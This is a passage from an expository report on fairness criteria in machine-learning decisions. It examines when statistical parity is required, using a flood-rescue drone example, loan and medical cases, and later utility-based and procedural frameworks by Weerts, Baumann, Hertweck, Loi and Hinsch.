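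Hertweck and colleagues think fairness calls for parity here. Everyone in the flood needs rescue equally, and nobody should have to die for living in a thinly populated area. So everyone equally deserves to be saved and should have the same chance of rescue, whatever group they belong to.

They suppose that none of the injustice rule's conditions hold, so the rule does not apply to the example. People are born with different dispositions to live in cities or suburbs, so the groups lack equal potential. Nobody pressures anyone to live in either place. If life's bias does play a part, it is just. For this last possibility, they use the economist Thomas Schelling's model, in which people with only a mild preference for neighbours from their own group gradually end up living apart.

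A luck egalitarian might question whether the example is free of injustice. If the suburban residents aren't responsible for where they live, and living there makes them more likely to die, that seems to be the kind of inequality luck egalitarians call unjust. The example is still a counterexample to the injustice rule, because the rule also requires equal potential, which is missing. But for a luck egalitarian, it then shows only that equal potential is the wrong condition, and leaves open whether the case for parity always depends on some injustice.

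### What the example owes to the theory of equal opportunity

The drone example comes from a theory that Loi had helped to develop. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, adapted a definition of equal opportunity from economics. Let m be the benefit a person deserves, judging only by things they are accountable for, and let w be the benefit they actually get. The person's advantage is u = w − m. A system gives people equal opportunity in Rawls's sense if those who deserve the same have the same chances of each level of advantage, whatever their group:

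P(u ≤ x | m, A = a) = P(u ≤ x | m, A = b) for every x and m

Suppose everyone deserves the same benefit (m = 1) and the benefit is the positive decision itself (w = D). Then u is 0 for everyone the system selects and −1 for everyone else. The two groups have the same chances only if the system selects them at the same rate, which is statistical parity. If people instead deserve a positive decision only when their true outcome is positive (m = Y), the same definition gives separation.

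Parity thus follows from assuming that people are equally deserving and that the decision is itself the benefit. Neither assumption concerns potential, injustice or measurement, so the theory is a natural place to look for a case where parity is a duty but the injustice rule doesn't apply.

A medical example in the same paper shows how much the second assumption matters. An invasive examination is worth 1 to a patient who has the suspected disease and −1 to one who doesn't, and avoiding it has the reverse values. Every patient deserves the better result. A perfect predictor gives it to all of them, even if one group has more of the disease and so gets more examinations. Heidari and colleagues present the case as an application of parity, but the benefit here is a correct decision rather than a positive one, so equal opportunity doesn't require equal examination rates. The congenital disorder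 example has the same structure.

*Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) accepts equal opportunity as the right principle but objects to reducing moral reasoning to mathematical proofs, because this hides the moral views that practitioners need to be able to state. Hertweck and colleagues say that the theory inspired their example, but they don't rely on the proof. They consider the case for parity in the example intuitively strong.

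### Equal flights or equal chances of rescue?

The intuition they appeal to is about prospects of rescue, whereas parity is about decisions (here, flights). An example with numbers invented for this report shows that equalizing one need not equalize the other. Suppose 1,000 people are stranded in each area and there are enough drones for 90 flights. A flight to the city saves one person with probability 0.8, and a flight to the suburbs does so with probability 0.4. The table gives the expected number of rescues.

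| Policy | Flights to city | Flights to suburbs | Saved in city | Saved in suburbs | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most people | 90 | 0 | 72 | 0 | 72 |
| A compromise | 60 | 30 | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Equal flights | 45 | 45 | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| Equal chances of rescue | 30 | 60 | 24 | 24 | 48 |

Statistical parity requires equal flights to the city and the suburbs, but someone in the city is then twice as likely to survive as someone in the suburbs. If everyone equally deserves to be saved and should therefore have the same prospects, the dispatcher has to send twice as many drones to the suburbs as to the city. The argument for parity therefore supports the policy in the last row, which violates parity.

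Loi and Heitz have each since co-written a paper that fits this reading. In *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) hold that equally deserving people should have the same expected benefit whatever their group, which in the flood means equal chances of rescue. In *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz argue that fairness concerns what decisions do to people's lives.

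One could try to save the example by giving flights the same chance of success everywhere, so that equal flights mean equal prospects. This removes the original reason for favouring the city, but cost can replace it. Suppose every flight succeeds with probability 0.6, but flights to the suburbs cost more. An algorithm that minimises costs then sends all 90 drones to the city and saves 54 people there. Equal flights would cost more and save the same total, 27 people in each area. Parity seems clearly right here, and it doesn't depend on equal potential, injustice or faulty measurement. The second half of the injustice rule therefore fails too, though the original drone example doesn't quite refute it.

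### How many lives is fairness worth?

In the original example, fairness means that fewer people survive. Each flight that the dispatcher moves from the city to the suburbs is expected to save 0.8 fewer people in the city and 0.4 more in the suburbs, so two more people in the city die for every extra person saved in the suburbs. Equalizing the chances of rescue leaves 24 fewer survivors than the policy that saves the most people.

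Hertweck and colleagues anticipate this objection. They reply that it is utilitarian, and that a real concern for fairness can be expected to conflict with maximising utility. But they also take the lives lost into account, and favour a compromise that gives up some rescues for a more balanced result. They admit that this example is less robust than the first, and their earlier method shows why. In the disease case, nobody had a claim against the accurate decision. In the flood, people in the suburbs have a claim against a policy that abandons them, and people in the city have a claim against any change that lowers their own chances, so the two claims have to be weighed against each other.

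Philosophers who have studied such choices disagree about how to do this weighing. In *Probabilities in Tragic Choices* (2008), Eduardo Rivera-López considered a rescuer who can save only one of two people and is more likely to succeed with one of them. He concluded that some version of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, was the most promising answer. Bradley (2009) argued that rescuers should save the greater number. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* is closer to Hertweck and colleagues' view. It argues that giving each person a chance of survival has moral value, but that rescuers must balance this against saving the most people, including when the odds of success differ.

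It also matters whether the rescuer equalises chances between groups or between individuals. Loi and colleagues ask only for equal expectations between groups that matter socially. The philosopher John Broome holds the more demanding view that each individual with an equally strong claim should have an equal chance. A policy that saves 24 of 1,000 people in each area meets Loi and colleagues' standard, but it might fail Broome's if people on flat roofs are much easier to reach than people in attics.

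The compromise raises a question about what the injustice rule means when it requires parity. If it means that parity is the right policy all things considered, the original flood isn't a counterexample, because Hertweck and colleagues don't recommend full parity there. If it means only that fairness gives some reason for parity, which other reasons may outweigh, the flood can serve as a counterexample. But then the disease example has to show that there is no such reason at all, since a defender of the rule could otherwise say that there was one and accuracy outweighed it. So it matters that Hertweck and colleagues deny that anyone has even a weak claim against the perfect predictor. On this weaker reading of the rule, their two examples are consistent.

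The version in which suburban flights only cost more avoids the problem, because equal flights then lead to no extra deaths and parity can be the right policy all things considered. A strict utilitarian would still send every drone to the city if the money could do more good elsewhere, but wouldn't have accepted the injustice rule in the first place.

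## What have later authors put in place of the rule?

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi ended their 2021 paper by suggesting that a fairness criterion be judged partly by how decisions distribute utility, meaning how much each decision benefits or harms the person it is about. They did not offer a new rule. Most later work on the problem takes this approach, and Hertweck, Heitz or Loi co-wrote much of it.

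### A fifth space for benefit and harm

Hilde Weerts, Lambèr Royakkers and Mykola Pechenizkiy of Eindhoven University of Technology gave the fullest response, in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* They add a utility space after the potential, construct, observed and decision spaces. This space represents a decision's utility for the person it affects, which can also depend on what that person is really like.

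In one of their examples, a company invites applicants to interviews, and every applicant is qualified enough to benefit, so a gap in invitations is also a gap in utility. In another, a hospital gives preventive treatment with severe side effects. As with the congenital disorder, the groups can have unequal treatment rates and still do equally well.

Weerts and colleagues conclude that parity can be the right measure when the groups have equal potential, unjust life's bias has made their abilities unequal, and a positive decision benefits everyone who gets it. Under these conditions, if people with the same potential should get the same utility, the groups should get positive decisions at the same rate. The hospital case fails the last condition, because the treatment harms anyone who doesn't need it.

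This is the correction that the congenital disorder example suggested. Weerts and colleagues also correct the injustice rule's treatment of measurement bias. They derive parity from measurement bias only by also assuming that the groups have equal abilities, an assumption that was dropped from the injustice rule.

The repaired rule gives sufficient conditions for requiring parity but doesn't claim they are necessary, so the flood example doesn't refute it. It still doesn't cover gaps that are only partly unjust. The condition that everyone benefits is also too weak, because people can benefit by different amounts. Suppose an interview is worth 2 units to an unemployed applicant and 1 to an employed one, and half of one group but a tenth of the other is unemployed. An invitation is then worth 1.5 units on average in the first group and 1.1 in the second, so equal invitation rates produce unequal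 utility. Weerts and colleagues recognise such differences as a separate source of unfairness, and accept that correcting for them has no general connection to parity or separation.

### When enforcing parity misses its purpose

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Weerts and colleagues apply this to fairness criteria. A system adjusted to satisfy parity may not be fair, even if a fair system would satisfy parity. They test this on a method by Hardt, Price and Srebro that sets a separate cut-off score for each group and, where necessary, picks at random between two cut-offs.

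The method works well when a bias is uniform. If managers mark every member of one group down by about 5 points, lowering that group's cut-off from 70 to 65 corrects for the bias.

It works badly when a bias hides who needs help. Weerts and colleagues imagine a disease that is equally common in two groups but more often has no symptoms in one of them. As an illustration, suppose 100 of every 1,000 people in each group are ill, and the hospital's test finds all 100 in one group but only 60 in the other. Parity requires treating 40 more people in the second group, but the hospital has no evidence about which of the remaining 940 to choose. On average, fewer than 2 of the 40 would be ill, and the rest would get the side effects without any benefit. Because the groups have equal abilities and there is measurement bias, even the older rule, Proposition 3.3, would require parity here.

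Another problem with random cut-offs is that, if a model is less accurate for one group, they can equalise the error rates only by making the model worse for the other group. In hiring this might still help someone, since each wrongly rejected applicant frees an interview slot, but in medicine nobody gains from another patient's wrong diagnosis.

Weerts and colleagues also question how much a correction at a single decision point can achieve. A company that adjusts its cut-offs for job applicants does nothing about their schooling, and getting an interview doesn't guarantee them fair treatment in the rest of the selection process.

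### A general framework with parity as a special case

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, built a more general framework around utility. Loi and Heitz are the other two authors. Anyone who wants a group fairness criterion has to make four choices:

- Utility: how much each combination of decision and true outcome benefits or harms the person.
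- Relevant groups: which socially important groups to compare.
- Claim differentiator, written J: what feature, such as need or merit, gives some people a stronger claim than others.
- Pattern of justice: whether to equalise the groups' expected utility, raise that of the worst-off group as far as possible (maximin), give the worst-off group extra weight, or bring every group up to a minimum.

The framework reduces to statistical parity under conditions that Baumann and colleagues state exactly. The pattern is equality, and everyone has the same claim, so there is no J. A positive decision is worth the same amount, w₁, to everyone, whatever their group or true outcome, and a negative decision is worth some other amount, w₀. The expected utility of group a is then

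E(U | A = a) = w₀ + (w₁ − w₀) · P(D = 1 | A = a)

Two groups have equal expected utility exactly when they have equal acceptance rates.

The loan example shows what happens when a condition fails. The table gives the average utility per applicant under two assumptions. In the first, a loan is worth 5 units to everyone who gets it and a refusal is worth 0. In the second, a loan is worth 5 to someone who repays it but −3 to someone who defaults.

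| Policy | Group | Loan worth 5 to everyone | Default worth −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | First | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Perfect predictor | Second | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Best 45 from each | First | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Best 45 from each | Second | 2.25 | 1.05 |

If a loan is good for everyone who gets one, parity equalises utility between the groups. If default harms the borrower, parity leaves a gap between the groups and makes both worse off than the perfect predictor does. A bank that followed maximin and chose between only these two policies would pick parity on the first assumption and the perfect predictor on the second.

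The cause of a gap can affect the choice of J, though it is not one of these conditions. Someone who blames discrimination for the second group's low repayment rate may deny that ability to repay gives anyone a stronger claim to a loan, while someone who attributes the rate to free choices may accept that it does. Within the framework, this is a dispute about which J to choose, and the framework has no method for settling it.

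Baumann and colleagues give their own example of a drug that cures cancer but has side effects that spoil much of the following year for some patients. A hospital gives the drug only to patients who have a better than even chance of avoiding the side effects. Minority patients are less likely to get it because they have a higher risk of side effects, which is due to clinical trials that didn't recruit a representative sample. One could argue for parity on the ground that a risk of side effects doesn't make anyone less deserving of a cure.

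The argument looks different if harm is measured in healthy years lost. A treated patient loses nothing if the drug causes no side effects and 0.8 of a year if it does, while an untreated patient loses 0.4 of a year. If p is the chance of avoiding side effects, a treated patient loses 0.8 · (1 − p) of a year on average, which is less than 0.4 only if p is above 0.5. The hospital already treats every patient whose p is above 0.5. To reach parity, it would have to treat minority patients below that level or refuse majority patients above it, and either change would make the affected patients lose more healthy time on average. A minority patient with p = 0.3 would lose 0.56 of a year instead of 0.4.

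This verdict depends heavily on the figure for side effects. If they were equivalent to losing 0.5 of a year instead of 0.8, treatment would be worthwhile for anyone with p above 0.2. A hospital that kept its cut-off at 0.5 to save money would then be turning away patients who would benefit, and raising the minority's treatment rate could help the minority. So whether parity is a good idea can depend on how bad a year of side effects is, which the injustice rule leaves out.

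The framework became a chapter of Baumann's 2025 thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, in the part about measuring unfairness. The thesis lists it as a short workshop paper by the same four authors, *Unification, Extension, and Interpretation of Group Fairness Metrics for ML-Based Decision-Making* (2023).

### Fairness criteria as tests for biased mistakes

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, questioned whether a group criterion expresses an ideal of justice at all. Most theories of distributive justice are about what individuals should get. Real systems always fall short of such an ideal, and the shortfalls may harm one group more than another. They call this structural injustice and argue that the real purpose of group fairness criteria is to detect it. A system therefore needs to be tested both for how close it comes to the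 ideal for individuals and for whether its departures from the ideal are biased against a group.

Two examples show that a system can pass either test and fail the other. In the first, every student in a class deserves a B, but a biased teacher gives a C to everyone in a small group, say 5 of the 100 students. Then 95% of the class gets the right grade and the variance in grades is tiny, so the result looks close to the ideal. But the two groups' averages differ by a full grade.

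In the second, a bank clerk decides every loan application by tossing a coin. Group membership does not affect the result, so comparing group averages reveals nothing wrong. But if loans should depend at least partly on people's ability to repay, the clerk treats many individuals unjustly. Tossing a coin also satisfies statistical parity, as any lottery does.

The 2024 paper also warns against applying a theory about individuals directly to group averages. Suppose everyone needs 100 units to survive. In one group, 95 people have 101 units and 5 have none, for an average of about 96. In another, 95 people have 99 units and 5 have 200, for an average of about 104. If every group's average had to reach 100, the first group would fail and the second would pass, although 95% of the second group would starve. Baumann and colleagues had used this kind of rule for their minimum standard, so three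 of the four authors were in effect revising their own framework.

Hertweck and colleagues don't compare this view with their 2021 paper, but it implies a different role for parity. In 2021 they asked when a decision-maker must enforce parity. On the later view, the decision-maker first chooses an ideal for individuals, and a gap between groups is then a sign that the system's mistakes may be biased. This fits both old counterexamples without relying on potential. The perfect predictor of the congenital disorder makes no mistakes, so none can fall unfairly on one group. In the flood, the ideal is that everyone survives, and the failures fall mostly on the suburbs.

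The choice of ideal brings back the problem that equal potential was supposed to solve. Suppose one group is worse at selling because many of its members couldn't afford internships. If the ideal is to hire the best current salespeople, a company that does so perfectly makes no mistakes for a group test to detect. If the ideal is to reward potential, the same company wrongs many of the people who couldn't afford an internship. Hertweck and colleagues think the right theory of justice may vary with the context, which leaves this choice open.

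### Which groups count?

Loi and colleagues had drawn a similar line in 2023. They call an outcome unjust if people don't get what they deserve, where "deserve" stands for whatever justifies inequality, such as need or responsibility. Fairness, by contrast, concerns procedures. Their principle of fair equality of chances, which called for equal chances of rescue in the flood, requires that, for any groups g and g′ and any level of desert j,

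E(U | G = g, J = j) = E(U | G = g′, J = j)

This has the same form as the equality pattern in Baumann and colleagues' framework. Loi and colleagues present it as a necessary but not sufficient condition of fairness. A lottery always meets it but typically leaves many people without what they deserve.

They derive separation and sufficiency from the principle, but not parity. Suppose a city gives cash to keep children in school, and only children who would otherwise drop out deserve it. The cash is the benefit and the true outcome determines who deserves it, so the principle requires separation. If every child deserved the cash equally, the principle would require parity instead. The principle requires sufficiency in a stranger case, in which amateurs ask whether they can safely drive a racing car. The benefit is survival, and only those the organisers advised to race have a full claim to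 it.

The principle applies only to socially salient groups, such as those based on race or gender, which shape how people treat one another in many areas of life. Cangiotti and Loi (2022), in *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice*, show why some such limit is necessary. Suppose justice requires acquitting the innocent, and a court following a fixed procedure acquits 90 of 100 innocent defendants. Some set of facts, perhaps including the defendants' tone of voice or the temperature of the room, determined each verdict. If we group the innocent defendants by those facts, one group had a 100% chance of acquittal and the other had none, though their members were equally innocent. Such groups are morally arbitrary, meaning that they are defined by something other than guilt or innocence.

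The same regrouping is possible for any fixed procedure that makes mistakes, unless it convicts everyone or acquits everyone. So the only procedures guaranteed to be fair to every possible group are perfect ones, those two extremes, and lotteries. A court can use a theory of justice to decide who deserves acquittal, but not to decide which groups to compare. Cangiotti and Loi prefer to look for a better account of which groups are morally arbitrary, rather than give up on group fairness and simply minimise injustice. The restriction to socially salient groups is one such account, though Loi and colleagues defend it mainly by appeal to intuition.

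The injustice rule also doesn't explain why a company should compare ethnic groups but not people who could and couldn't afford an internship. Those who couldn't afford one have equal potential and unjustly reduced abilities, just as an ethnic minority does.

### Separating the procedure from the distribution

The philosopher Wilfried Hinsch rejects group fairness altogether. Employers and banks select individuals, he argues, and if a procedure treats every member of a group fairly, it makes little sense to say that it treats the group unfairly. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, therefore separates procedural fairness from distributive justice. In his account, the only formal criterion of procedural fairness is that predictions are equally reliable for every demographic group, which amounts to sufficiency. Whether the resulting distribution is acceptable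 is a question of distributive justice.

Hinsch defends this criterion by appealing to what a decision-maker knows. A bank about to refuse an applicant knows its own prediction but not whether the applicant would repay. He concludes that the relevant risk is the share of refused applicants who would have repaid, which should be the same for each group. Separation instead compares error rates among people with the same true outcome, which the bank doesn't know when it decides. Separation and sufficiency conflict when base rates differ, so Hinsch thinks unequal error rates are not in themselves evidence of unfairness.

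Loi and colleagues challenge this view with an example. An algorithm grades 303 papers by Buddhist students and 303 by Muslim students. In both groups, two-thirds of the A grades and two-thirds of the B grades are correct, so the algorithm meets Hinsch's parity requirement. But only 2 of the 102 Buddhists who wrote A papers get an A, compared with 200 of the 201 Muslims who did. Hinsch could object that such unreliable grades are unfair to everyone, since he also requires a reasonable level of accuracy. He would still have to deny that the algorithm discriminates against the Buddhists, which is hard to accept if students deserve the grade their work merits.

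Hinsch leaves statistical parity out of his account of fair procedures, but he supports something close to it on grounds of distributive justice. Senior managers and political leaders make decisions that affect everyone else, and their judgement reflects interests that tend to follow demographic lines. Hinsch thinks this supports proportional representation in such positions. The argument doesn't depend on equal potential or past injustice, but it covers only positions of power and wouldn't extend to loans or medical treatment. He adds that removing unjust inequalities also requires redistribution and other measures outside the selection procedure, which is one answer to whether a bank or a government should correct an unjust gap.

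### How later work cites the 2021 paper

Few of these works discuss the injustice rule directly. Among five that appeared between 2022 and 2026, only the one by Weerts and colleagues engages with the 2021 argument, which it discusses at length. Baumann's thesis cites the argument twice in passing in the introduction, once as further reading on terminology and once for the point that fairness metrics involve moral judgements. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi co-wrote the 2023 workshop paper and the 2024 paper, but neither paper cites it. Hinsch doesn't cite it either.

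Even Weerts and colleagues, who acknowledge the 2021 paper's counterexamples, sometimes write as if Hertweck, Heitz and Loi endorsed the rule they rejected. That rule calls for parity whenever groups have equal potential and unjust life's bias explains the gap.
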